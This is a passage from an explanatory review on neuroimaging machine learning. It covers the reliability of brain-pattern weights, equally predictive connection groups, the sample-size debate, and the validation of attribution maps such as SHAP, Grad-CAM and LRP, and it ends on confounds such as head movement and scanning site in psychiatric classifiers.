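A model with unreliable weights can still predict well. Suppose two regions are practically identical, each with a variance of 1 and with a covariance of 1 between them. The true weights are 1 and 0, but a model trained on one sample gives them weights of 0 and 1. The differences Δ are 1 and −1, so the mean squared prediction error due to the wrong weights is ΔᵀΣΔ = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The error in the transformed weights, ΣΔ, is also zero. Swapping weights between near-duplicate features barely changes either the predictions or the transformed weights, so accuracy and the reliability of transformed weights can improve together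 while the raw weights remain unstable.

The high reliabilities also call for caution, because a pattern can be reliable even when the model predicts poorly. For mental health, kernel ridge had a reliability of 0.53, although its predictions correlated with the children's actual scores at only 0.07, which is about half a percent of the variance. Without a penalty, a model's transformed weights match the result of comparing each connection with the outcome separately, so any extra reliability must come from the penalty. Chen and colleagues suggest that reliability improves because predicted scores are less noisy than measured ones. Another likely reason is that the penalty smooths the pattern by the covariance of the connections, which is much the same in any large group of people. Two patterns can then look similar even if the model has found little about the outcome. This would also help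 to explain why the reliability of the transformed weights varied so much in Tian and Zalesky's smaller samples. For fluid intelligence, the standard deviation between splits was 0.25 around an average of 0.18, so in some splits the two halves probably gave patterns of opposite sign.

### Nine groups of connections that predict equally well

Rudin expected a limited data set to allow many equally good models, one of which would probably be simple enough to interpret. But having many equally good models also makes it hard to say that any one of them reflects the brain basis of an illness.

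In *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12,200 children and young people from four American data sets. Their main method was connectome-based predictive modelling, which correlates every connection with the outcome in the training set, keeps the most strongly correlated ones and predicts from their combined strength. Researchers normally discard the rest, but Adkinson and colleagues ranked all the connections among 268 regions and divided them into ten non-overlapping groups of about 3,580. Group 1 contained the connections that a normal study would keep. The team trained a separate model on each group, redoing the ranking within each training set to avoid leakage.

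Groups 1 to 9 all predicted language ability and executive function (skills such as attention and working memory) better than chance in three data sets. In the Philadelphia data, with 1,291 people, the correlation between predicted and actual executive function was 0.33 for group 1, 0.32 for group 2 and 0.31 for group 6. Across the three data sets and two abilities, group 1's average lead over groups 2, 5 and 6 was at most about 0.04, based on the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals.

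The models also worked on people from other studies. Adkinson and colleagues trained on each of the three data sets and tested on the other two, for a total of 12 tests across the two abilities. Groups beyond the first succeeded in all 12. When the researchers trained on executive function in Philadelphia and tested on 428 people from a different project, group 1 reached a correlation of 0.14 and group 9 reached 0.13. A team could therefore have validated its model externally without learning that its pattern was one of several that worked.

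The brain networks behind these predictions differed greatly between groups. For executive function in the Philadelphia data, connections between visual association areas and the frontoparietal network were prominent in group 1 but contributed less in groups 2 to 5. On average, the network contributions in one group's model explained 13% of the variance in the contributions in another's. For groups 1 and 3 in the Philadelphia data, they explained 0.5%.

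It seems odd that connections with weak links to the outcome should predict as well as those with strong ones. Adkinson and colleagues' explanation is that the strongest connections tend to duplicate one another. If k connections each correlate with the outcome at r, and with one another at ρ, their sum correlates with the outcome at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 3,580 connections, a strength of r = 0.10 and an overlap of ρ = 0.16 give a correlation of 0.25. Connections half as strong (r = 0.05) give the same correlation if they overlap less (ρ = 0.04).

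Ridge regression, which accounts for overlap between connections, weakened the effect. Its predictions got worse from each group to the next, although later groups still carried information. Group 1 beat group 2, but only just significantly (p = 0.048). The decline was also steadier when the team removed the influence of other regions from each connection, and when it used diffusion scans, which trace the brain's wiring instead of its activity. Much of the near-equality therefore seems to come from redundancy in functional connectivity and from a method that simply pools connections.

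The usual interpretation still failed with ridge regression, however. When Adkinson and colleagues trained a ridge model on all the connections at once, its pattern was closest to group 1's in only a third of the comparisons, and the model was less accurate than the one using group 1 alone. By contrast, *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* (2024) reports that selecting the best-correlated connections reduced both accuracy and reliability when predicting age from connectivity, so the benefit of selection seems to depend on the task and method.

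### What to call "the depression network"

Adkinson and colleagues object to naming a model after the thing it predicts, as in "depression network", because the name suggests that these connections underlie depression and that the others don't. Their experiments did not include a depression classifier, but they predicted six scores from developmental and psychiatric questionnaires, including hyperactivity and separation anxiety, in 747 children. For all six, groups beyond the first were still useful. For a questionnaire on social communication, groups 2 to 7 had correlations of 0.15 to 0.16, compared with 0.14 for group 1. All of these predictions were weak. The models ranked the children a little better than chance, but their squared error was slightly higher than if every child had been given the average score.

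A team that selects a network and gets good accuracy has shown that those connections are enough for that accuracy. To show that they are also necessary, it would have to delete them, retrain the model on the remaining connections and find that accuracy falls sharply. If accuracy barely changes, other networks probably predict depression too.

Two teams that report different depression networks may therefore both have found real signals, with each keeping a different part of a widespread one. Adkinson and colleagues also suggest, on preliminary evidence, that different connections may suit different subtypes of patient, in which case the top-ranked group of connections would depend on the mix of patients recruited.

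Head movement and other confounds affect connections all over the brain, so they could also explain why many separate groups have some predictive power. Adkinson and colleagues found that lower-ranked groups still predicted the outcomes after adjusting for movement, age, sex, ethnicity and socio-economic status, but they acknowledge that these groups may be more prone to picking up unwanted information.

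The choice of network could also matter for treatment. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which stimulates the brain through the skull, has difficulty reaching deep regions. If the top-ranked connections are deep, a lower-ranked group nearer the surface might predict equally well and be easier to treat. But a connection that predicts symptoms need not cause them, as Adkinson and colleagues point out. Several equally good models therefore give a doctor more candidates for treatment without showing which would work.

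### How many people does a stable pattern need?

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) set off a long argument about sample size. Brain-wide association studies look for links between differences in people's brains and differences in their abilities or symptoms. Across three data sets with about 50,000 people in total, the median correlation between a single brain measure and a single trait was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. With 80 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.22 either way, so a true correlation of 0.06 could easily appear as 0.25 or −0.15.

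They then drew pairs of equal-sized samples and checked whether a significant link in one sample was also significant, with the same sign, in the other. This happened about 5% of the time with fewer than 500 people in each sample, and 25% of the time with almost 2,000. Most of the significant connections found in one small study would therefore not replicate in another.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, agreed with Marek and colleagues about single connections but not about models that combine many of them. They objected that Marek and colleagues had inflated the performance of such models by measuring it on the training data, and showed that cross-validation removed the inflation. In the Human Connectome Project data, 75 to 500 people were enough to replicate the predictions for five of the six measures they tried. They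 added that when a model predicts a changing state, such as pain, instead of a lasting trait, large samples mainly help in "accurately estimating local brain weights" and improve predictive accuracy less.

Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) replied to this critique by running the same code on the ABCD data, which come from more sites and a more diverse group of children. Of 64 combinations of brain measure and trait, 31% replicated when they trained on 1,000 children, 14% with 500 and none with 75. They also noted that Spisak and colleagues had chosen age and five related cognitive measures, which are among the easiest things to predict. They argued that accuracy in predicting traits keeps rising with sample size, so large samples improve accuracy as well as the weights.

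Their replication figures are rough. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues say that drawing repeatedly from one data set makes results look more reproducible than testing on new people would. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet, 2025) examines bias in this kind of calculation. The general direction of the sample-size effect is hardly in doubt, though. Thirion, in a commentary on the 2022 paper, called it a straightforward consequence of the law of large numbers that earlier work had already discussed.

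The neuroimaging blog Brainder (2022) pointed out that Marek and colleagues had shown that the three data sets had similar distributions of effect sizes, all centred near zero, but not that the effects were in the same places, which matters more for patterns. Three studies can each find that 1% of connections exceed some threshold, with no overlap between them. Brainder took this as a sign that the effects might not exist, in which case a larger sample would only measure their absence more precisely.

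The two sides disagree mainly about prediction. Spisak and colleagues argue that a moderate sample can be enough to predict, but this does not imply that it is enough to locate the signal, and they cite Tian and Zalesky on this point. A team with 80 people may therefore have a classifier that works modestly on new patients and a brain map that would look quite different if it had recruited 80 other people.

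### Does this apply to patients?

Most of this evidence comes from models that predict traits, such as cognitive scores, in large groups of mostly healthy people, not from classifiers that separate patients from controls. Tian and Zalesky warn that their conclusions may not carry over to diagnosis. An illness that changes the brain drastically should produce a more stable pattern than a small difference in intelligence test scores.

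Depression does not seem to be that kind of illness. Flint and colleagues found an accuracy of 61% for depression in a large sample. If the classifier's output follows a bell curve in each group and the groups are equal in size, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between output and diagnosis. This is close to the 0.26 that Tian and Zalesky's ridge model reached for overall cognition, where the reliability of transformed weights was 0.32 with 200 people in each half. The comparison is rough because the scans and the people differ, but it gives no reason to expect higher reliability with 80 people.

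Some researchers have looked for stable patterns in patients directly. *Learning stable and predictive network-based patterns of schizophrenia and its clinical symptoms* describes a classifier that used connection strengths and data from many sites. It was 74% accurate, compared with 52% for guessing.

In the 2025 preprint *Unsupervised feature computation-based feature selection robustly extracted resting-state functional connectivity patterns*, Yamashita, Itahashi and colleagues tested whether connections selected in one group of patients were also abnormal in another. They argue that classifier weights are a poor guide to this, because training favours connections with little noise over those that differ most between patients and controls. Their method first combines many connections into a summary measure without using the diagnoses, then selects individual connections.

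One study selected connections using 138 people with depression and a larger group of controls, then measured those connections in 181 other patients and 338 other controls, scanned on different machines. The average gap between patients and controls was 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for connections chosen by conventional methods that use the diagnoses. The gaps were 0.37 and 0.28 for schizophrenia, and 0.17 and 0.16 for autism, which is almost no improvement. The depression result is evidence that a pattern can come back in new patients, although the study included several times as many people as a typical one. A single connection with a gap of 0.40 standard deviations would classify only about 58% of people correctly.

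## Can a black box be explained after it has been trained?

A linear model has one weight per feature, so a team can draw the weights on the brain or convert them into an activation pattern. A deep network may have hundreds of thousands of parameters, most of which don't correspond to any one place in the brain. To find out what a trained network relies on, researchers usually make an attribution map, which scores each part of a scan by its contribution to the network's output. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviews about 400 neuroimaging studies that tried to explain deep networks with this or other methods.

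### Five ways to make an attribution map

Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. Researchers cover one part of the scan, run the network again and record how much the answer changes. Suppose a network gives a patient's scan a 92% probability of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers replace the contents of a cube 30 mm wide with the average of healthy people's scans, and repeat this as they move the cube around the brain. The invented results below include the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that supports memory and shrinks early in the disease.

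| Part replaced | Probability of Alzheimer's | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | |
| Left hippocampus | 71% | 21 points |
| Right hippocampus | 80% | 12 points |
| Both | 35% | 57 points |
| A patch of visual cortex | 91% | 1 point |

The map gives the left hippocampus a score of 21 and the right a score of 12. But replacing both lowers the probability by 57 points, far more than the combined score of 33, because damage on either side is enough to keep the probability high. Rahman and colleagues point out that occlusion covers one region at a time and so misses features that act together.

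The result also depends on what fills the occluding cube. A black cube resembles missing tissue, so covering the hippocampus with one could raise the network's predicted probability of Alzheimer's. Occlusion is slow, too. With a scan of 100 by 100 by 120 voxels and a cube 20 voxels wide that moves ten voxels at a time, the network has to run 891 extra times for each patient.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) handles the overlap between regions with a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It adds the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. In the example, the probability is 35% with both hippocampi replaced. Restoring the left one adds 45 points if it goes first and 21 if it goes second, so its share is 33. The right one adds 36 if it goes first and 12 if it goes second, so its share is 24. The shares add up to the full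 57 points. With 100 regions there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so software estimates the shares from a sample of them.

Other methods work backwards through the network instead of rerunning it on altered scans. A gradient map, which can be computed in a single backward pass, shows how much the network's output would change if each voxel became slightly brighter. For a linear model, the gradient map is the weight map, so it also includes the suppressors.

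Gradients don't show what produced a score that has levelled off. Suppose a network's score rises by one for each per cent of hippocampal volume lost, up to a maximum of 20. For a patient who has lost 30%, slightly more or less loss would not change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the loss produced the whole score. A variant called integrated gradients starts from a reference scan, averages the gradient along the path to the patient's scan, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two scans. If the reference has no volume loss, the gradient is 1 for the first two-thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is ⅔ × 30 = 20, the full score. But the result depends on the reference, and brain scans have no obvious one. Another variant, SmoothGrad, needs no reference and averages the gradients from many copies of the scan with random noise added.

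Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works only with convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse maps, one per filter. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the maps up, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the scan. If the network has halved the resolution three times, 1.5 mm voxels become cells 12 mm wide, roughly the width of the hippocampus.

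Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, while keeping the total the same. One common rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) × Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in one layer, aⱼ is the activity of unit j in the layer before, and wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight between them, or zero if that weight is negative. If a unit with a relevance of 0.9 receives inputs of 2, 1 and −1, the first input gets 0.6, the second 0.3 and the third 0. Other rules also count the negative inputs.

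### Networks that highlight the hippocampus

Alzheimer's disease is a natural test for these maps because researchers already know a lot about where it damages the brain. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, trained a convolutional network on grey matter maps from 663 people, of whom 189 had Alzheimer's dementia, 220 had mild cognitive impairment and 254 were healthy. The network distinguished people with dementia from healthy people with an AUC of at least 0.91 in each of three other samples, which together included 1,655 people.

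LRP maps of this network gave the most relevance to the hippocampus and nearby areas. In the German test sample, relevance there was higher in people with a smaller hippocampus, with a correlation of −0.87. Dyrba and colleagues also took one healthy person's scan, halved the grey matter inside a 30 mm cube and moved the cube across the brain. The places where this raised the network's estimated probability of Alzheimer's were the same ones that LRP highlighted. This is better evidence than the maps alone because it measures how the network responds to a change, although it comes from a single scan.

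Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, compared heatmaps with a meta-analysis of 77 earlier studies of tissue shrinkage in a total of 3,817 patients and controls. They trained 32 networks on scans from 250 patients and 252 controls. The best network was 87% accurate, compared with 81% for a linear support vector machine. They measured how well each heatmap matched the meta-analysis with the Dice overlap, which is twice the number of voxels the two maps share divided by the sum of their voxel counts. The overlap was 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.54 for guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a sharper one), 0.50 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.48 for the linear model's weights.

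The networks' lead is small, and the comparison favoured them. For each score, Wang and colleagues tried 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold and kept the one that best matched the meta-analysis. They also used the linear model's raw weights, which Haufe and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to where the signal is. An activation pattern would have been a fairer choice, because the meta-analysis pools ordinary group comparisons. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues brightened the hippocampus in half of 10,000 synthetic scans made from one person's brain. The linear weights overlapped with the brightened area better (0.69) than LRP (0.58) or guided Grad-CAM (0.59), and about as well as integrated gradients (0.70).

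### What agreement with known anatomy proves

Researchers who know that Alzheimer's shrinks the hippocampus will tend to accept a map that highlights it and distrust one that doesn't. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* describes earlier Alzheimer's studies that judged their maps by visual impression. If a map highlights the wrong area, visual impression cannot show whether the map is wrong or the network relies on that area. A plausible map may also be wrong, because the network may rely on something else.

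Doctors may learn little even from a correct map. Dyrba and colleagues also tried to recognise dementia from hippocampal volume alone, which commercial radiology software already measures. This gave AUCs of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 in the three test samples, compared with 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95 for the network. If the maps are right, the network mostly learned to measure hippocampal volume.

Checking an explanation against known anatomy is also least useful for disorders such as depression, where explanations would be most valuable, because researchers have not agreed on a brain region to compare with.

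### Tests with a known answer

To judge the maps themselves, researchers need data with a known right answer. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, began with a minimal definition in which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They made artificial images by adding a signal pattern that depended on the label, a distractor pattern that did not, and random noise. The best classifier for such data is linear, so a method's errors could not be attributed to a complicated model. Most of the methods they tried, including LRP and SHAP, could not distinguish the informative pixels from suppressors.

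The head-size example shows how SHAP can mislead. The illness enlarges region 1, region 2 reflects only head size, and the model subtracts region 2 from region 1. In a patient whose head is one standard deviation smaller than average, the illness and the small head cancel out in region 1, so its volume is exactly average, while region 2 is one unit below average. The model correctly outputs 0 − (−1) = 1. The common version of SHAP fills in a missing region with values from other people, regardless of the patient's other regions. It gives region 1 a share of 0 and region 2 a share of 1, so the whole diagnosis seems to rest on a region that the illness does not affect.

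Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a similar pair of features that cover permutation importance, the test that shuffles one feature's values between people. If the noise in both features has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor gets a third as much importance as the informative feature.

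Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the map. The model uses region 2, so an engineer checking the model would want to see it highlighted. The same map would mislead a neuroscientist who took it as a picture of the illness. Wilming and colleagues chose a definition that suits the neuroscientist.

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, applied the test to brain scans. They took two-dimensional MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy young adults and added three to five artificial white lesions to each slice. The lesions were round in half the slices and irregular in the other half, and the network had to classify each slice by lesion shape. To score a map, the team selected as many of its brightest pixels as there were lesion pixels and calculated the share that fell inside the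 lesions.

The researchers started with two networks of the same kind. One came pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and they pretrained the other to tell men from women using 24,924 lesion-free brain slices. They then retrained from one to all five blocks of convolutional layers on the lesion task, with 15 random starting points for each setting.

All but the least retrained networks were more than 90% accurate. On the 2,371 test slices that every network classified correctly, the quality of the maps differed greatly between methods, and maps of individual slices ranged from very good to very poor. The networks pretrained on photographs were more accurate, but among equally accurate networks, those pretrained on brain scans gave better maps with every method. A team with few labels that chooses its pretraining by accuracy alone could therefore get worse explanations.

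The scoring may be too harsh. All the lesions in a slice are of the same type, so a network could classify the slice from just one of them. A faithful map would then highlight that lesion, miss the others and get a low score.

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used unaltered scans and chose labels whose location in the brain was known. They trained networks on scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank to predict measurements of single regions, such as the volume of the caudate, a small structure deep in the brain. Before training, they subtracted the part of each measurement that the rest of the brain could predict. The networks could no longer predict a measurement when its region was removed from the scans, so the team counted anything a map highlighted outside that region as an error.

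Grad-CAM often failed to pick out the target region, even in these simple tasks, and LRP highlighted many unrelated regions. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, including on a harder task with real white matter lesions that differed from person to person. On everyday photographs, however, LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP's usual rules draw relevance towards high-contrast edges, such as the borders of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Dyrba and colleagues used a rule of this type.

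Removing the target region shows that a network needs it, but not that the network uses nothing else. Subtracting the shared part of a volume creates a situation much like the head-size example, since a network may need other regions to estimate that part. Some of the supposed errors could therefore be suppressors. The networks also trained on tens of thousands of scans, so SmoothGrad's success may not carry over to a network trained on 80 people.

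### Scrambling the network

Another test, which needs no known answer, is to replace some of the trained network's weights with random numbers and make the map again. If the map explains what the network learned, it should change. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this randomisation test in 2018, using networks that recognise photographs. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sharpens a gradient map by passing back only positive signals, failed because its map stayed nearly the same after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on guided backpropagation, also failed.

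Guided Grad-CAM also came a close second in Wang and colleagues' comparison with the meta-analysis. Its good match may therefore come partly from the anatomy visible in the scans, and less from what the network learned about Alzheimer's.

Passing the randomisation test is not enough either. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, tested six networks that sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour or none. The networks were about 95% accurate and their maps passed the test, but the maps were poor at locating the tumours that experts had outlined. The maps may have been wrong, or the networks may have relied partly on something besides the tumour. Almost all the tumour-free images in the collection came from one source, so a network could have learned to recognise that source.

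Oliveira and colleagues warn against treating expert outlines as the truth, because experts can overlook a real sign of disease that a network has found, and a correct map would then look wrong. That objection is weaker for a visible tumour than for a psychiatric illness.

### Different maps of the same network

Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from brain scans, then mapped which regions influenced its estimates in people with multiple sclerosis and in healthy controls. The ventricles mattered more in the patients according to LRP, but less according to SmoothGrad. The network and the scans were the same, so a team that used only one method could have published either conclusion, depending on which method it chose.

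Related explanation methods tend to agree, but others can disagree. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports that integrated gradients correlated at 0.96 or more with a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input. But in one of its models, plain gradients correlated with integrated gradients at −0.35. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

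*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues that many such disagreements are harmless because the methods calculate different things. For the patient who has lost 30% of the hippocampus, the gradient is zero, while occlusion, which replaces the hippocampus with a healthy one, removes the whole score. Both results are correct because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and occlusion that of a large one. On this view, a disagreement points to a fault only if the methods explain the same output in the same way, with the same reference scan.

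That defence works only if readers know what each map measures. In their paper on linear data, Wilming and colleagues complain that many authors never specify what readers may conclude from a method's results. Researchers can also choose the method that gives the most favourable result. A team that makes five maps and publishes only the most plausible one makes its explanation look better, just as trying 50 pipelines can inflate accuracy.

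### Retraining on a small sample

A deep network starts training with random weights, so it can reach a different solution each time, even on the same people, and changing the people adds more variation. Dyrba and colleagues trained ten networks in cross-validation, each on about 600 people, with any two sharing eight-ninths of their training data. The networks recognised dementia in the German sample almost equally well, with a mean AUC of 0.94 (SD 0.013). But the correlation between hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume ranged from −0.88 to −0.44, so volume accounted for 77% of the variation in relevance in one network and 19% in another.

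Dyrba and colleagues also describe a study in which Eitel and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data and compared five kinds of map. LRP and guided backpropagation were the most consistent. This may not be a strength of guided backpropagation, because its maps would also be consistent if they barely depended on the trained weights.

Training is unreliable at these sample sizes. Wang and colleagues trained 32 networks on about 320 scans in each round, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87% depending on the design. The maps would presumably vary even more with 80 people, though none of these studies trained on so few. Averaging the maps from several random starts removes one source of variation, but not the effect of who happened to be in the sample. A team can measure that effect by comparing the average maps from split-half training, as with linear models.

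### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2019) argues against post-hoc explanation on logical grounds that would hold even if the methods did better in tests. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it and could replace it. Any other explanation must sometimes misrepresent the model. If an explanation is right for 90% of patients, the doctor can't tell which patients are in the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start.

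The argument applies most directly to methods that replace the black box with a simpler model, such as LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME hides random parts of a scan, collects the black box's predictions and fits a linear model to them, and the linear model's predictions can differ from the black box's. An occlusion map makes no predictions of its own. It accurately records how the black box's output changed when the team covered each part of the scan, and errors arise when people infer more than that from it.

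Rudin also objects that saliency maps show where a network gets its information but not what it does with it. A map that highlights the hippocampus does not show whether the network responded to its volume, its brightness or an edge blurred by head movement.

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that a partly faithful map can still expose a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the illness. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. An explanation method showed that it relied on the snow. Other researchers found that some systems for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image.

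Something similar may happen with brain scans. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a classifier whose map formed a rim around the brain. The researchers suspected that the rim came from their image processing, which includes digitally removing the skull, and did not treat it as a finding about autism. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* reports that removing the skull, a routine step, can lead classifiers to learn a shortcut.

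A map can help find shortcuts without being right every time. If it highlights a suspicious area, the team can remove that area, retrain the network and check whether accuracy drops. But a normal-looking map does not rule out a shortcut, because the method may have missed it or it may lie inside the expected region. For instance, a scanner that makes the whole brain slightly brighter also makes the hippocampus brighter.

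The usual reason to accept an imperfect explanation of a black box is that the black box predicts better than an interpretable model. There is little evidence that it does when trained on a few dozen patients, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanation is harder to answer in that case than for a network trained on 60,000 scans.

### Current advice

Rahman and colleagues say that neuroimaging researchers often choose an explanation method without considering its weaknesses. They advise basing the choice on the type of network, the task, the available computing power and the kind of explanation needed. They note that one method can rarely be swapped directly for another, and that networks with built-in explanations, such as those that show which parts of the input they weight most heavily, still need checking after training.

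Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad for structural scans, with some smoothing and thresholding of the result. They advise caution with Grad-CAM and would treat LRP as provisional until someone develops rules suited to brain images. They tested mostly one type of network and no functional scans.

Most published work does not meet these standards. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, which covers 123 studies, found that explanations are often just pictures, with no test of whether they are stable, faithful to the network or useful to clinicians. The basic checks are feasible for a small team. Dyrba and colleagues trained each network in about 35 minutes on a desktop computer, so retraining ten times to see whether the map stays consistent would take about six hours.

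## How do neuroscientists check that a pattern reflects the illness?

A pattern can reappear in new people, and an attribution map can correctly show what a network responds to, even if neither reflects the illness. Patients differ from healthy volunteers in many ways besides their diagnosis, and a classifier can use any of these differences, called confounds, that show up in the scans.

In the imagined study of 80 people, the 40 patients with depression may be older than the 40 controls, move more in the scanner and take antidepressants. If the team scanned its own patients but took its controls from a public collection, the two groups were also scanned on different machines. The classifier might reach 80% accuracy by detecting any of these differences.

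### Diagnosing ADHD without a scan

In 2011 the ADHD-200 competition gave researchers scans and personal data from 973 people at eight sites. Some had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and the others were healthy. Twenty-one teams competed to diagnose the people in a test set. The best entry, from the University of Alberta, used no scans, only personal data such as age, sex, IQ and scanning site. It was 62.5% accurate, according to Ghiassian, Greiner and colleagues (2016), in *Using Functional or Structural Magnetic Resonance Images and Personal Characteristic Data*.

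Participants' sex carried much of the information. In the test set, 49% of the healthy people were female, compared with 22% of those with ADHD. Predicting ADHD for every male and no female would have been correct for about 62% of the 171 test participants with a known diagnosis. The competition also scored teams on the type of ADHD, so this 62% isn't strictly comparable with the teams' scores.

Doctors diagnose ADHD more often in boys, so sex is a legitimate predictor of diagnosis, but it can be known without a scan. Sex is also easy to predict from a scan, as Tian and Zalesky showed. A classifier given only scans can therefore score better than chance by predicting sex, without detecting anything about ADHD.

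For this reason, researchers should compare a scan-based classifier with one that uses only personal data, and with guessing. Ghiassian and colleagues later reached 69.6% on the 171 test participants by combining structural scans with personal data. That is far above the 55% from calling everybody healthy, but only seven points above the entry that used no scans, which is about the margin of error for 171 people.

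A classifier can also predict the diagnosis from the scanning site. Suppose one hospital contributes 80 patients and 20 controls, and another contributes 20 patients and 80 controls. A classifier that only identifies the scanner, perhaps from its typical brightness or noise, will be 80% accurate.

### How head movement can look like a brain network

Inspecting the map seldom exposes a confound, and head movement shows why. When someone moves in the scanner, the signal changes in many voxels at once. Suppose two regions have unrelated activity, each with a variance of 1, and movement adds the same fluctuation, with variance m, to both. The correlation between them is then

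m / (1 + m)

If m is 0.1 in the controls and 0.3 in the more restless patients, the correlations are 0.09 and 0.23. The patients seem to have a stronger connection between the two regions, although their brains work the same way as the controls'.

Movement affects neighbouring regions in similar ways, so it tends to strengthen short connections more than long ones. The resulting map is smooth and roughly symmetrical, with clusters of regions that seem to work together, so it looks much like a brain network. A researcher could easily find earlier studies that link some of those regions to mood.

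The tests in the previous sections would not reveal the mistake, because the difference in connectivity really is in the scans. Haufe's transform would display it correctly, and an accurate attribution method applied to a deep network would highlight it. It would also appear in a second group of patients if they were restless too.

If a study leaves out everyone who moves during the scan, its classifier may also fail for people who can't lie still. *Does the current state of biomarker discovery in autism reflect the limits* notes that scan quality varies with age, IQ and sensory sensitivity, and that studies have often left out preschool children and people with intellectual disability.

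### Matching, subtracting and testing elsewhere

The simplest method is to choose controls who resemble the patients. Easley, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Opaque ontology*, matched each of 5,861 people with a diagnosis to a control of the same sex who was as close as possible in age and head movement. They chose the controls from 31,225 healthy people in UK Biobank. A team that recruits 40 volunteers has far fewer people to choose from. Matching also can't account for antidepressants, because healthy people don't take them, or for differences that nobody measured.

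A team can instead subtract the effect of a confound from each feature. Suppose that, among the 64 training people in one round of cross-validation, the strength of a connection rises by 0.05 for every extra 0.1 mm of average head movement. The team then subtracts 0.05 for every 0.1 mm of a person's average movement, using the same slope for the training people and the 16 test people. Calculating the slope from all 80 people would be a form of leakage.

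Subtracting the estimated effect of movement can also remove part of the illness's effect. If depression raises a connection by one unit, movement has no effect on it, and patients move more than controls by one standard deviation, then people who move more will still have higher values on average, because more of them are patients. The slope fitted to everyone is 0.2 units per standard deviation of movement, so the correction reduces the real difference between the groups from 1 to 0.8. Estimating the slope from the controls alone avoids this, but uses only about 32 people.

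Subtracting a straight line leaves any curved effect in the data, so researchers should check whether the correction worked. Kohoutová, Heo and colleagues, in *Toward a unified framework for interpreting machine-learning models in neuroimaging*, suggest training a second model on the confounds alone, such as the recorded head movements. If this model predicts neither the diagnosis nor the main classifier's answers, movement probably doesn't explain the main classifier's success. With 80 people, though, the second model may fail just because the sample is small. Kohoutová and colleagues regard the search for confounds as open-ended, since some may never have been measured.

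With data from several hospitals, a team can train a classifier on all but one of them, test it on the one left out and repeat this for each hospital. Recognising a scanner then doesn't help the classifier, because it has never seen data from the test hospital's scanner. Ordinary cross-validation can mix hospitals between the training and test sets. It can also leave subtler links between the two sets. Kohoutová and colleagues mention relatives in the same study, people scanned on the same day and volunteers tested at the same point in the academic year.

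External validation tests the classifier on data from another study, where recruitment and equipment also differ, so it catches confounds peculiar to the original study. But if patients everywhere move more than controls and take similar drugs, a classifier that detects movement or medication will still pass.

### The autism challenge

Autism research has one of the largest pooled collections of scans, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), with data from 24 centres. Even so, according to *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, the accuracy of published autism classifiers ranges from 60% to 90%, depending partly on sample size and cross-validation method.

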